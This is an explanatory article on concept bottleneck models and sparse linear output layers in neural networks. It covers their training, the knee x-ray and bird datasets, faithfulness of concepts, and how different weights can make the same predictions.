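# Concept bottlenecks and linear output layers in neural networks: what they make readable and what they do not

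## How a network is built around a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first estimates a short list of named properties, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur or whether a bird has black wings. It then computes the answer from those estimates alone, often with a single layer of weighted sums simple enough for a person to read. Researchers build networks this way so that users can see which properties a prediction rests on, check the estimates against the image, and correct any that are wrong. Since 2020, they have also found many ways the list can mislead users.

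### Layers, weights and losses

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, and people call the numbers along the way units, neurons or features. For an image, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel. A unit in the next layer multiplies each number below it by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. A layer that skips the nonlinear step is a linear layer:

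$$z_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij} h_j$$

Here the $h_j$ are the incoming values, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $b_i$ is the constant. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Extra layers therefore add nothing without nonlinear steps between them, which are also why nobody can read a deep network's rule off its weights.

When the question is a yes/no question, the last layer produces a score without upper or lower limit, called a logit, and the logistic function converts it into a probability:

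$$\sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 6 gives 0.998. With many possible answers, such as 200 bird species, the network produces one logit per answer, and a similar formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one.

Training sets the weights. The developer supplies examples with known answers and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. The loss could be the squared difference between predicted and true severity, for example. An algorithm computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

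The training examples fix the right value for the last layer only. What the units in earlier layers respond to is settled during training by whatever lowers the loss. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, describes these hidden units as features that nobody observes directly but that help with prediction. They have no names and need not correspond one by one to anything a person would name, though this looks like less of a problem than it once did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's individual neurons make as sparse a set of building blocks as the features that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder, a second network used to obtain interpretable features. Some hidden units may well have a meaning, but nobody chose it beforehand, and someone has to look for it after training.

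### Putting names on one layer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the concept bottleneck its present name and a method for building one into almost any network. The method resizes one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and adds a term to the loss that trains each unit to match the human label for its concept. Each training example needs the input $x$, the concept labels $c$ and the answer $y$, but the trained model needs only $x$.

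With $d$ numbers in the input and $k$ concepts, the model is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)), \qquad g: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^k, \qquad f: \mathbb{R}^k \to \mathbb{R}$$

The concept detector $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of estimated concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The hat distinguishes these estimates from the labels $c$. The head $f$ turns the list into the prediction $\hat{y}$ (or into one score per class). Task accuracy measures how well $\hat{y}$ matches $y$, and concept accuracy measures how well $\hat{c}$ matches $c$, averaged over the concepts.

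In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) liken the one-unit-per-concept layer to the "localist" representations of early neural network research, in which a single unit stood for a single thing. The resemblance is limited to that layer. According to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), the detector in most of these models is a deep network and only the head is simple. The design therefore lets a reader follow how the model gets from "bone spur" to the diagnosis, but how it gets from pixels to "bone spur" stays as opaque as in any other network.

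In the knee x-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues, each image measures 512 by 512 pixels, so $x$ is a list of 262,144 numbers. These go into ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Koh and colleagues retrained its last 12 convolutional layers on knee x-rays. A pretrained network used this way is called the backbone. A linear layer turns the backbone's features into ten concept values. Eight of them grade bone spurs (osteophytes) and hardened bone (sclerosis), each at four places: the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone. The other two grade how far the joint space has narrowed on the inner and outer sides. All ten values are standardised so that 0 is the average over the training images and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

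Suppose the detector outputs 1.8 for narrowing on the inner side, 1.2 for a spur on the inner shin bone, and numbers close to 0 for the other eight concepts. The head receives only these ten numbers, not the image, and outputs 2.1 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A radiologist who looks at the image and decides that the spur is an artefact can replace the 1.2 with the value for "no spur", which is called an intervention, and run the head again to get the severity the model would have predicted without the spur.

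### Knees and birds

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The network predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the radiologists' usual severity scale. Radiologists assign that grade by looking at narrowing and spurs, so the concepts come close to defining the answer. This makes the task about as favourable a case for a bottleneck as any in medicine.

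The labels are less reliable than the clinical terms suggest. The study's radiologists graded most of the concepts only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zeros. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist looked and found none or that no radiologist graded spurs at all. Because of the missing grades, the concepts also could not distinguish grade 0 from grade 1 in most cases, so Koh and colleagues merged the two, leaving a four-level scale. They dropped 8 of the 18 original concepts because at least 95 percent of the training x-rays showed no sign of them. The detector could not learn these concepts from so few positive examples, and including them made the severity predictions worse. The head for the remaining ten is deep, a small three-layer network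 with about 3,000 weights, so no single weight gives the effect of a spur on the grade.

To train a model to name bird species, Koh and colleagues used Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, not birders, had marked each photograph for 312 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They disagreed a lot, with one worker calling a belly red where another called it rufous. Koh and colleagues settled the disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were marked "black wings", all of them got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote. The backbone is Inception-v3, another image network pretrained on ImageNet. The head is a single linear layer with one weight for each pairing of an attribute and a species, 22,400 in all. Knab and colleagues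 list the 2020 paper under linear heads, but only the bird model has one; the knee model's head is not linear.

After the vote, the concept labels form a table with 200 rows, one per species. Every photograph of a species gets the same row, even if it shows the crow with its wings out of view or the female whose plumage differs from the male's. A detector could therefore score perfectly against these labels by recognising the species and outputting its row, without locating a wing. This would work less well with the knee labels, because two knees with the same grade can have different spurs.

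Caltech, which hosts the bird dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have processed some of the test photographs. This overlap makes absolute accuracies on birds higher than they would be on new photographs. It should matter less for comparisons between a bottleneck and an ordinary network with the same backbone, because both start from the same weights.

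### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, and most later work uses one of them.

In the independent scheme the detector and the head never meet during training. The detector learns to predict the concept labels from the images. The head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

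The index $i$ runs over training examples and $j$ over concepts, $L_Y$ is the loss on the answer, and $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$. Training the head here requires no images, only a table of correct concept values and answers. In use, however, the head must work with the detector's imperfect estimates.

The sequential scheme trains the detector the same way, freezes it, and then trains the head on the detector's estimates. If the detector regularly overestimates spurs on the outer shin bone, the head can learn to discount those estimates.

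In the joint scheme both parts train together on one combined loss:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the concept term drops out, leaving an ordinary network with a narrow layer of $k$ units and nothing to tie those units to their names. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, no improvement in the answer can outweigh even a small concept error, so the concept labels alone determine the detector and the head has to fit the detector's output, as in the sequential scheme. In between, training can move a concept value away from its label whenever the improvement in the answer exceeds $\lambda$ times the increase in concept error. Koh and colleagues describe this as letting the model refine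 its version of the concepts, though it could also be described as letting the concepts drift.

The chosen $\lambda$, which gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The bird value multiplies a sum over 112 concepts, so the concept term has more weight than it would with a single concept.

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) say that joint training gives the best task performance, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. Sequential training does better than this suggests. Its concept detector is trained exactly as in independent training, so its concept accuracy is the same, and on the knee x-rays its task error equalled that of the joint model. Knab and colleagues found that joint and sequential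 training are both widely used, with no dominant choice, while independent training has the drawback that both parts need concept labels.

For yes/no concepts, the designer also chooses the form in which values reach the head. In the independent scheme, the head trains on zeros and ones. In the sequential and joint schemes, Koh and colleagues connected the head to the detector's logits. Logits of 2 and 6 both mean "yes, black wings", but the second contributes three times as much to a linear head's output. Values passed to the head as continuous numbers are called soft concepts, and values that the model first rounds to yes or no are called hard concepts. Soft concepts are much more common.

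### From attributes in 2009 to bottlenecks in 2020

Systems made predictions from named properties before deep networks were used for this. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for attributes such as "smiling" or "wavy hair", each on at least 1,000 labelled faces, using hand-designed features such as the direction of edges around the eyes. A final classifier then compared the two lists of attribute scores. This cut the error on a standard benchmark by about 24 percent compared with the best earlier method, even though some of the attribute classifiers were poor (the one for wavy hair was right 64 percent of the time). The final classifier was nonlinear, so there was no readable rule for combining the named scores. Kumar and colleagues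 also tried scores that describe only a resemblance, such as how much a mouth looks like that of a particular reference person, and these did slightly better than the attributes.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used named properties for a different purpose, to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. Detectors for attributes such as colour and shape can learn from pictures of other animals, and a written description of the new animal in terms of those attributes is then enough to identify it. Their dataset covers 50 kinds of animal. Its 85 attribute values describe each kind of animal rather than each picture (ISTA, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, 2009), so the bird dataset's table with one row per species had a precedent.

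Both systems worked in stages, with hand-designed features at the bottom. End-to-end networks, which learn every step from pixels to answer together, soon became more accurate than such systems, as Koh and colleagues recount, and bottlenecks were then used mostly for problems with very few training examples. This left the impression that naming the intermediate steps reduces accuracy. Deep networks with concept layers reappeared from 2018 for specific tasks, including the diagnosis of retinal disease. The 2020 paper then argued for using them more generally, reporting accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on both the knee and bird tasks. Of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025, and more than 80 percent deal only with images.

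### What a reader has to know before the layer explains anything

Suppose the model grades a knee as severe and displays a high value for joint space narrowing. That value explains the grade only if three conditions hold, and each can fail on its own.

The reader has to know what each value means. Knab and colleagues separate choosing and defining the concepts, which people can do on paper, from tying them to patterns in the data, which the detector has to learn. A careful definition of "bone spur" does not ensure that the unit with that label responds to bone spurs. A concept is faithful if its value tracks the named property in the data the model is used on. A good score on held-out images from the hospital that supplied the training images is only partial evidence of that.

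The reader also has to know how the head combines the concept values. A linear head's weights give the rule directly, but with a deep head the reader has to change values and watch the output. Either way, the rule describes how the model predicts the disease, not what causes it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it, so a head might rightly give it a large weight.

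Finally, the answer must depend on the image only through the concepts. The architecture partly ensures this, since $f$ has no input except $\hat{c}$. In networks that predict concepts on the side but compute the answer from the image by a separate route, editing a concept does not change the answer. Some designs add a side channel, an extra path from the image to the head, to make up for an incomplete concept set, and then an edit changes only part of what the head uses. Closing off other paths limits where information can flow, but not what the values in $\hat{c}$ contain. The usual assumption, which Knab and colleagues write as $y \perp x \mid c$, is that once the concepts are known, the image adds nothing further about the answer. This assumption is about the subject matter, such as knees or birds, and it is false whenever the concept list omits something relevant. The missing information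 is then either lost, which reduces accuracy, or carried in the values of concepts whose names do not cover it, which is called leakage.

Moreau and colleagues count an explanation from such a model as faithful when the model detects the concepts properly and the values encode only what the concepts mean. They set no separate condition on how the values combine, because they assume that a person will be able to read the head.

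## What a linear output layer lets a reader check

A linear head is simple enough that a person can redo the last step of a prediction on paper. It has one fixed weight $w_k$ for each concept and one constant $b$, the bias, and it computes a score:

$$s = b + \sum_k w_k \hat{c}_k$$

Each product $w_k \hat{c}_k$ is concept $k$'s contribution to the score. For a yes/no question, the score is the logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability.

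### One score worked through

Suppose a head estimates whether a knee has arthritis from three concept values between 0 and 1, with a bias of -1.2.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.60 |
| Hardened bone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The contributions add up to 3.03, and the bias brings the score down to 1.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. A reader can see that the bone spur contributed most, even though the detector gave narrowing a higher value, and that hardened bone contributed very little. All three weights are positive, so raising any of the values makes the diagnosis more likely.

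The reader can also work out how correcting a concept value would change the output. Changing the spur value from 0.8 to 0 lowers the score by 1.60 whatever the other two values are, leaving 0.23 in this case. The change in probability depends on the other values. Here the probability falls from 0.86 to 0.56, but if narrowing were already 0, the same correction would lower it from 0.62 to 0.25.

Contributions are less reliable to read than the effects of edits because they depend on where the scale has its zero. Suppose the average spur value in the training data is 0.7, and the designer feeds the head the difference from that average. The weight stays at 2.0, the bias rises by 1.4 to 0.2, and every knee gets the same score as before. But for a knee with a spur value of 0.8, the spur's contribution falls from 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.60 to 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.20. Both numbers are correct, but 1.60 is measured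 relative to a knee with no spur, and 0.20 is measured relative to a knee with the average spur value.

Concept values can be negative when they are logits or differences from an average. A negative value times a negative weight raises the score, so the absence of a concept then counts in favour of the answer. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, mark such concepts with "NOT" when they display a prediction.

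A linear output layer for many classes has a separate set of weights for each class, and only the differences between the class scores affect the prediction. If the concept "black wings" has a weight of 3 for both crow and raven, it does not help separate the two species, however large its contribution looks in an explanation of "crow".

### Too many terms to read

These checks are easy with three concepts. But suppose a head has 500 concepts, of which five contribute 0.5 each and the other 495 contribute about 0.01 each. The five add up to 2.5 and the rest to almost 5, so a display of the top five would leave out about two thirds of the score. The head is still linear and anyone could check the addition, but nobody could keep all the reasons for the answer in mind.

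The usual remedy is to make the head sparse, which means training it so that most weights are exactly zero. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this with the elastic net, an older method from statistics that adds a penalty on the weights to the prediction loss $L$:

$$\min_{w,b} \; L(w,b) + \lambda \Big[ \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_k w_k^2 + \alpha \sum_k |w_k| \Big]$$

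The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The slope of the squared part shrinks along with the weight, so this part makes weights smaller but rarely makes them zero. The slope of the absolute-value part stays the same as the weight shrinks, so a weight that improves the predictions too little becomes exactly zero.

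In the simplest case, with squared-error loss and standardised concepts that are uncorrelated with each other, there is a formula for the result. If $a$ is the weight a concept would get without any penalty, the elastic net gives it

$$w = \text{sign}(a)\,\frac{\max(|a| - \lambda\alpha,\; 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and two concepts have unpenalised weights of 2.0 and 0.4. The squared penalty alone ($\alpha = 0$) shrinks the weights to 1.33 and 0.27, so both concepts stay in the explanation. The absolute-value penalty alone ($\alpha = 1$) shrinks them to 1.5 and 0, so the weaker concept drops out. De Santis and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which makes the penalty almost entirely absolute-value.

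In practice, the developer fits a series of heads, starting with a $\lambda$ so large that every weight is zero and lowering it until almost every concept is in use. The developer then picks one head, balancing accuracy against the number of concepts it uses. Getting a particular number of concepts this way takes a lot of trial and error, according to *Concept Flow Models* (2026). *Clarity* (2026) describes other methods that penalise the number of nonzero weights directly or learn an on/off switch for each weight.

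To compare output layers of different lengths, *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues object that this limits the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and five weights each, for example, the model can use at most 15 concepts, even if examples of one class look very different. They instead count how many concepts it takes, for each image and class, to cover 95 percent of the summed absolute contributions. In the knee example, all three weights are nonzero, but narrowing and the spur together supply 2.95 of the total 3.03, or 97 percent, so the count is two.

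The accuracy lost to sparsity depends on how few concepts the designer lets the output layer use. In experiments on five datasets in *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), accuracy was only slightly higher with all the concepts than with 30 effective concepts. Most of the work below aims for about five, where the loss is easier to see.

### Sparse heads on ordinary networks

Wong and colleagues took networks that others had already trained, rather than building concept bottlenecks, and replaced only the last layer with a sparse one. Their main image model was a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 2,048 features feeding into its last layer. They chose the sparsest last layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best. With about 20 features per class, accuracy fell only from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

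They then tested how much each head's accuracy depends on its largest weights. With only the ten largest weights per class, the original dense head got 58.5 percent of images right, and with only the remaining weights it got 55.2 percent. So someone who reads only its top ten features would miss others that can classify the images nearly as well. For the sparse head, the corresponding numbers were 69.8 and 10.8 percent. The dense head's top features mattered even less in a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With only its top five features, that head was close to guessing (53.1 percent), and without them it lost almost no accuracy (91.3 percent).

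Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the sparse head to predict the model's output. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pictures illustrating five features that the head uses for a class, along with their weights, but not the class name. They then had to pick which of three images the model had given the highest probability of belonging to that class. They succeeded 63 percent of the time with the sparse head and 36 percent with the dense one, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Part of this gap comes from the task's design, because five features are about a quarter of those a sparse head uses for a class and a tiny fraction of those a dense head uses, but a person reading a real explanation would also see only a few features.

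A readable sum also helps to trace errors. For over 30 percent of the sparse head's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero gave the right answer. Annotators who weren't told the true or predicted class agreed about 70 percent of the time that the top feature for the predicted class was present in the misclassified image, compared with 17 percent for randomly chosen features. Many of these mistakes therefore came from a pattern that really was in the image, such as red tips, which the model had learned to associate with maracas.

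But none of these features had a name, so a reader could follow the sum without knowing what its terms meant. A line of the explanation would read "feature 1,207, weight 0.4". To find out what feature 1,207 responds to, Wong and colleagues had to generate images that activate it strongly, highlight parts of real images, or make word clouds for text. Concept bottlenecks try to supply these names.

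### Five features per class

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) shortens the sum further. Every weight in its output layer is 0 or 1, there is no bias, and each class uses exactly five features, so a class's score is the sum of five numbers. An optimisation program selects 50 of the network's 2,048 features and assigns them to classes so that no two classes get the same five. The rest of the network then trains further with these assignments fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

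| Head on a ResNet-50 | Features per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, features left as they were | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| Elastic net, features trained further (SLDD-Model) | 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| QPM, weights of 0 or 1 | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

Most of the improvement over the plain elastic net probably comes from adapting the features, since the earlier SLDD-Model also does this and achieves nearly the same improvement with ordinary weights. The 0/1 weights make classes easy to compare. In the QPM trained on ImageNet, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ in one, which responds to the dog's head. A reader can therefore predict that the model may confuse the two breeds when the head is out of view. Norrenbrock and colleagues show a photograph of a Doberman without a visible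 head that the model labels a Rottweiler.

The five features still have no given names, and many of them could not have a single one. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Birds and cars have almost nothing in common except colour, yet the model used many features for both. To separate the meanings, they recorded which units inside the network were active whenever a feature responded, and looked for distinct clusters. The clusters split every shared feature cleanly into a bird part and a car part in every network architecture they tried.

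On ImageNet, with 50 features and five per class, each feature serves 100 classes on average, and it is hard to think of any property that matters equally to 100 kinds of object. When the model could answer with a list of candidate classes long enough to contain the right class 88 percent of the time, splitting the features reduced the lists to 66 percent of their previous length on average. The unsplit features had been adding to the scores of classes unrelated to the image. A reader of the original QPM could therefore check every addition in the output layer and still misunderstand what the features represented.

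De Santis and colleagues built a sparse output layer that reads named concepts. They extracted features from a trained network with a sparse autoencoder, had the language model GPT-4.1 name the features and label images for them, and trained a concept layer on those labels. With explanations of about five concepts, the model classified 73.7 percent of birds correctly, compared with 76.7 percent for the original network. The figures were 72.2 and 76.2 percent on ImageNet, and the gap was largest for skin lesions, at 72.8 and 79.4 percent.

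In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, with a large contribution from the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When De Santis and colleagues set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. The linear head makes it easy to identify the concept responsible for the error, but it doesn't show why the detector found ovoid nests in the image.

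### Different weights, same predictions

Even when the concept names are right and the sum has few terms, other weights may fit the data equally well. For example, if "black wings" and "black back" are either both present or both absent in every training photograph, their input columns are identical, and only the sum of their two weights affects the head's predictions on those photographs. The table below shows four heads that make the same predictions on every training image.

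| Weights (wings, back) | Score when both are 1 | Score after setting "black back" to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, -1) | 2 | 3 |

One head gives weight only to the wings, another gives weight only to the back, and the last counts a black back against the species. Setting "black back" to 0 therefore leaves the score unchanged in the first head, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third. The same differences would appear with a new bird that has black wings and a pale back. A reader can work out the exact effect of an edit on a given head, but the training data did not determine which of these heads the model would learn.

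Of the four heads, the elastic net selects (1, 1) because that head has the smallest penalty. The absolute values of the weights add up to 2 for the first three heads and to 4 for (3, -1), so the absolute-value part of the penalty rules out only (3, -1). The squares add up to 4 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but to 2 for (1, 1), so the squared part is smallest for (1, 1). The equal weights come from the penalty, so a reader can't conclude from them that the birds' wings and back are equally important.

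Real concepts seldom agree perfectly, but they often agree closely enough for many different weights to do almost equally well. Statisticians call the collection of all models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, worked out what this set looks like for a linear last layer when the rest of the network stays fixed. Near the best weights $w^*$ the loss is approximately

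$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights with a loss below some limit therefore form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse, centred on $w^*$. In directions where the loss rises slowly the ellipsoid is long, and the weights can move far without harming accuracy. With black wings and black backs, the loss does not rise at all when one weight goes up and the other goes down by the same amount, so the set stretches on forever in that direction.

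Donnelly and colleagues use the shape of the set to find, in seconds, an equally good head that doesn't use a given input. The inputs in their networks are similarities to stored image patches, called prototypes. In one bird model, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two look fairly different. In a skin lesion model, they cut the prototypes from 21 to 12, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. But the method found no equally good head that omitted one suspicious prototype. When they removed it anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy dropped to 57.9 percent. The set therefore also shows which weights the data do determine, which a single trained head cannot show.

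Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for such alternatives among full concept bottleneck models. They trained ten models together on one shared backbone, each with its own small adjustments to the backbone, concept detectors and linear head. An extra term in the loss rewarded the models for producing different concept values from the same image. A model counted as equally good if the sum of its concept and task error rates was within 0.03 of a reference model's, or about 1.5 percentage points on each.

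One of their datasets is Animals with Attributes 2, a successor to the animal dataset of Lampert and colleagues. All the models they show recognise a beaver, but for different reasons. One relies on gnawing teeth and small size, together with signs that the animal does not live in the desert or the bush. Another relies almost entirely on what is missing, such as stripes and the ability to fly. A third depends mostly on the absence of hands. (Feng and colleagues describe missing concepts like these as support for "beaver", but the sign rule they give, a positive weight times a negative value, would lower the score. Readers of such a display need to check the signs as well as the labels.)

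The models' top-ten lists of most important concepts contained 59 different concepts in total. The total was still 43 for qualifying models that were trained without a reward for disagreement and differed only in their random starting weights. For birds, the two totals were 63 and 51. Anyone who trains a single concept bottleneck model and reads its most important concepts gets one of these lists, largely by chance.

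The choice between about equally accurate models can affect fairness. In a test on photographs of celebrities, ten models predicted wavy hair about equally well. For each model, Feng and colleagues compared the share of wavy-haired people it detected among the young with the share it detected among everyone else. The difference ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A developer can pick the fairest model but, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, could also pick the one with the most presentable reasons.

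These models differ in their detectors as well as their weights, so the problem is broader than in the black-wings example. The different detectors also make the alternatives more useful. If all ten models shared one faulty stripe detector, choosing another head could reduce its influence, but every head would still receive the same faulty value.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Some simple rules are beyond a linear head whatever its weights. Suppose a diagnosis applies when the joint space has narrowed on exactly one side of the knee, and write $s(1,0)$ for the score when only the inner side has narrowed. Because the head adds up separate contributions, it always satisfies

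$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)$$

Both sides of this equation contain each weight once and the bias twice, so they are equal for any choice of weights. But the rule requires a negative score for no narrowing and for narrowing on both sides, which would make the left side of the equation negative, and a positive score in the other two cases, which would make the right side positive. No choice of weights can therefore satisfy the rule. The designer can solve this by adding a concept for "narrowing on both sides". With a bias of -0.5, a weight of 1 for narrowing on each side and a weight of -2 for the new concept, all four scores have the correct sign. But someone has to know that the combination matters, and the list of concepts grows quickly if it has to include every pair.

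A weight also does not describe causes in the world, as the example of swelling and arthritis showed. It describes how the model uses a feature, which can expose a flaw in the model. Wong and colleagues found such a flaw in a language model that detects toxic comments. The developers had retrained the model because an earlier version treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Using a sparse head, Wong and colleagues saw that the retrained model treated such words as strong evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had caught made it classify 74 percent of them as non-toxic, even though the word does not make an insult less toxic. The same change worked 62 percent of the time on the model with its original dense head, so the flaw was not specific to the sparse head.

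### Curves, trees and prototypes

Most concept-based models use a linear head, as Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, notes, but there are other heads that people can read. (Some designs let another network choose the weights afresh for each input, which makes a single prediction readable without giving one rule for all of them.)

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. In the neural version that Barbiero describes, a small network transforms each concept value separately, and the head adds up the results:

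$$s = b + \sum_k f_k(\hat{c}_k)$$

Each small network has one input and one output, so a reader can plot it and see, for instance, that narrowing has no effect on the score until it becomes severe. A radiologist could compare that threshold with clinical experience, which a single weight would not allow. Contributions still add up, so editing one concept still has the same effect whatever the other values are. For the same reason, additive models also cannot express "exactly one of the two". If the concepts are hard, the curves bring no benefit, because a curve used only at 0 and 1 can be replaced by a weight.

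A decision tree used as the head makes each prediction by following a path of true-or-false questions about concepts, as in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's (2024) *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. It handles "exactly one of the two" easily, by testing one side of the knee and then the other. A reader can check every step of the path and know that concepts not on it made no difference to this prediction. But concepts no longer have fixed effects, because changing one answer can send the image down another branch, where different concepts count. Trees also get long. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that soft concept values produce longer paths than hard ones, because the tree can split on the detector's confidence as well as its answer.

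Prototype networks keep the linear last layer, but its inputs measure how closely some part of the image resembles stored patches from training images, rather than named properties. The explanation then takes the form "this part looks like that part of a known crow". Readers can find some faults by looking at the stored patches. Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and the network learned to rely on the squares. They then asked 31 people recruited online, who needed no knowledge of machine learning, to remove the prototypes that focused on squares. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

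It is much harder to check whether a person would recognise the resemblance, because the network compares internal features, not the pictures themselves. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite an experiment by Baniecki and Biecek (2025) in which a prototype network classified birds using only pictures of cars as prototypes.

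## Whether a concept unit means what its name says

A reader who sees a high value for "bone spur" needs to know whether that unit responds to bone spurs. The usual evidence is concept accuracy, the share of held-out images on which the unit's output matches the human label. But a unit can match the labels by detecting something else that accompanies the concept. Suppose the joint space is narrowed in 95 percent of knees with a bone spur and 5 percent of knees without one. A unit that responds only to narrowing is then correct about "bone spur" 95 percent of the time. It is wrong about every knee that has one sign without the other, and those are the knees for which a radiologist would most want separate values.

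Accuracy also overstates how well a unit detects a rare concept. If 5 percent of birds have a red throat, a unit that always outputs "no" is 95 percent accurate. Researchers therefore often use precision, the share of a unit's positive outputs that are correct, and recall, the share of actual positives that it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is close to 1 only when both are.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a formula for when a concept is faithful, meaning that its value tracks the named property on the data the model is used on. A concept detector $g$ with weights $\theta$ is faithful if its weights achieve

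$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{task}}}\big[L(g_\theta(x),\, c)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of images in the model's actual task, $c$ holds their true concept values and $L$ is the loss. A test set measures this only if its images resemble those of the task and its labels are right. The definition is also relative: if the backbone's features contain little information about spurs, the best possible spur unit counts as faithful even though it is often wrong.

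Koh and colleagues tested how bottleneck models handle a change of background. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background. For example, all robins in the training set might appear against the sky. They then reassigned the backgrounds for the test images. The models got about 7 percent of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3 percent for models trained and tested on the original photographs. Much of the increase probably comes from units that had learned to use the background. Attributes such as "black wings" appear on many species, and so against many backgrounds. The effect would likely have been larger if each attribute had belonged to a single species.

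### Where concept labels come from

A unit can only be as good as the labels that define it. People supplied the labels for the knee and bird models, which took a lot of work. The bird photographs alone needed about 3.7 million labels. Most datasets have no labels like these, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

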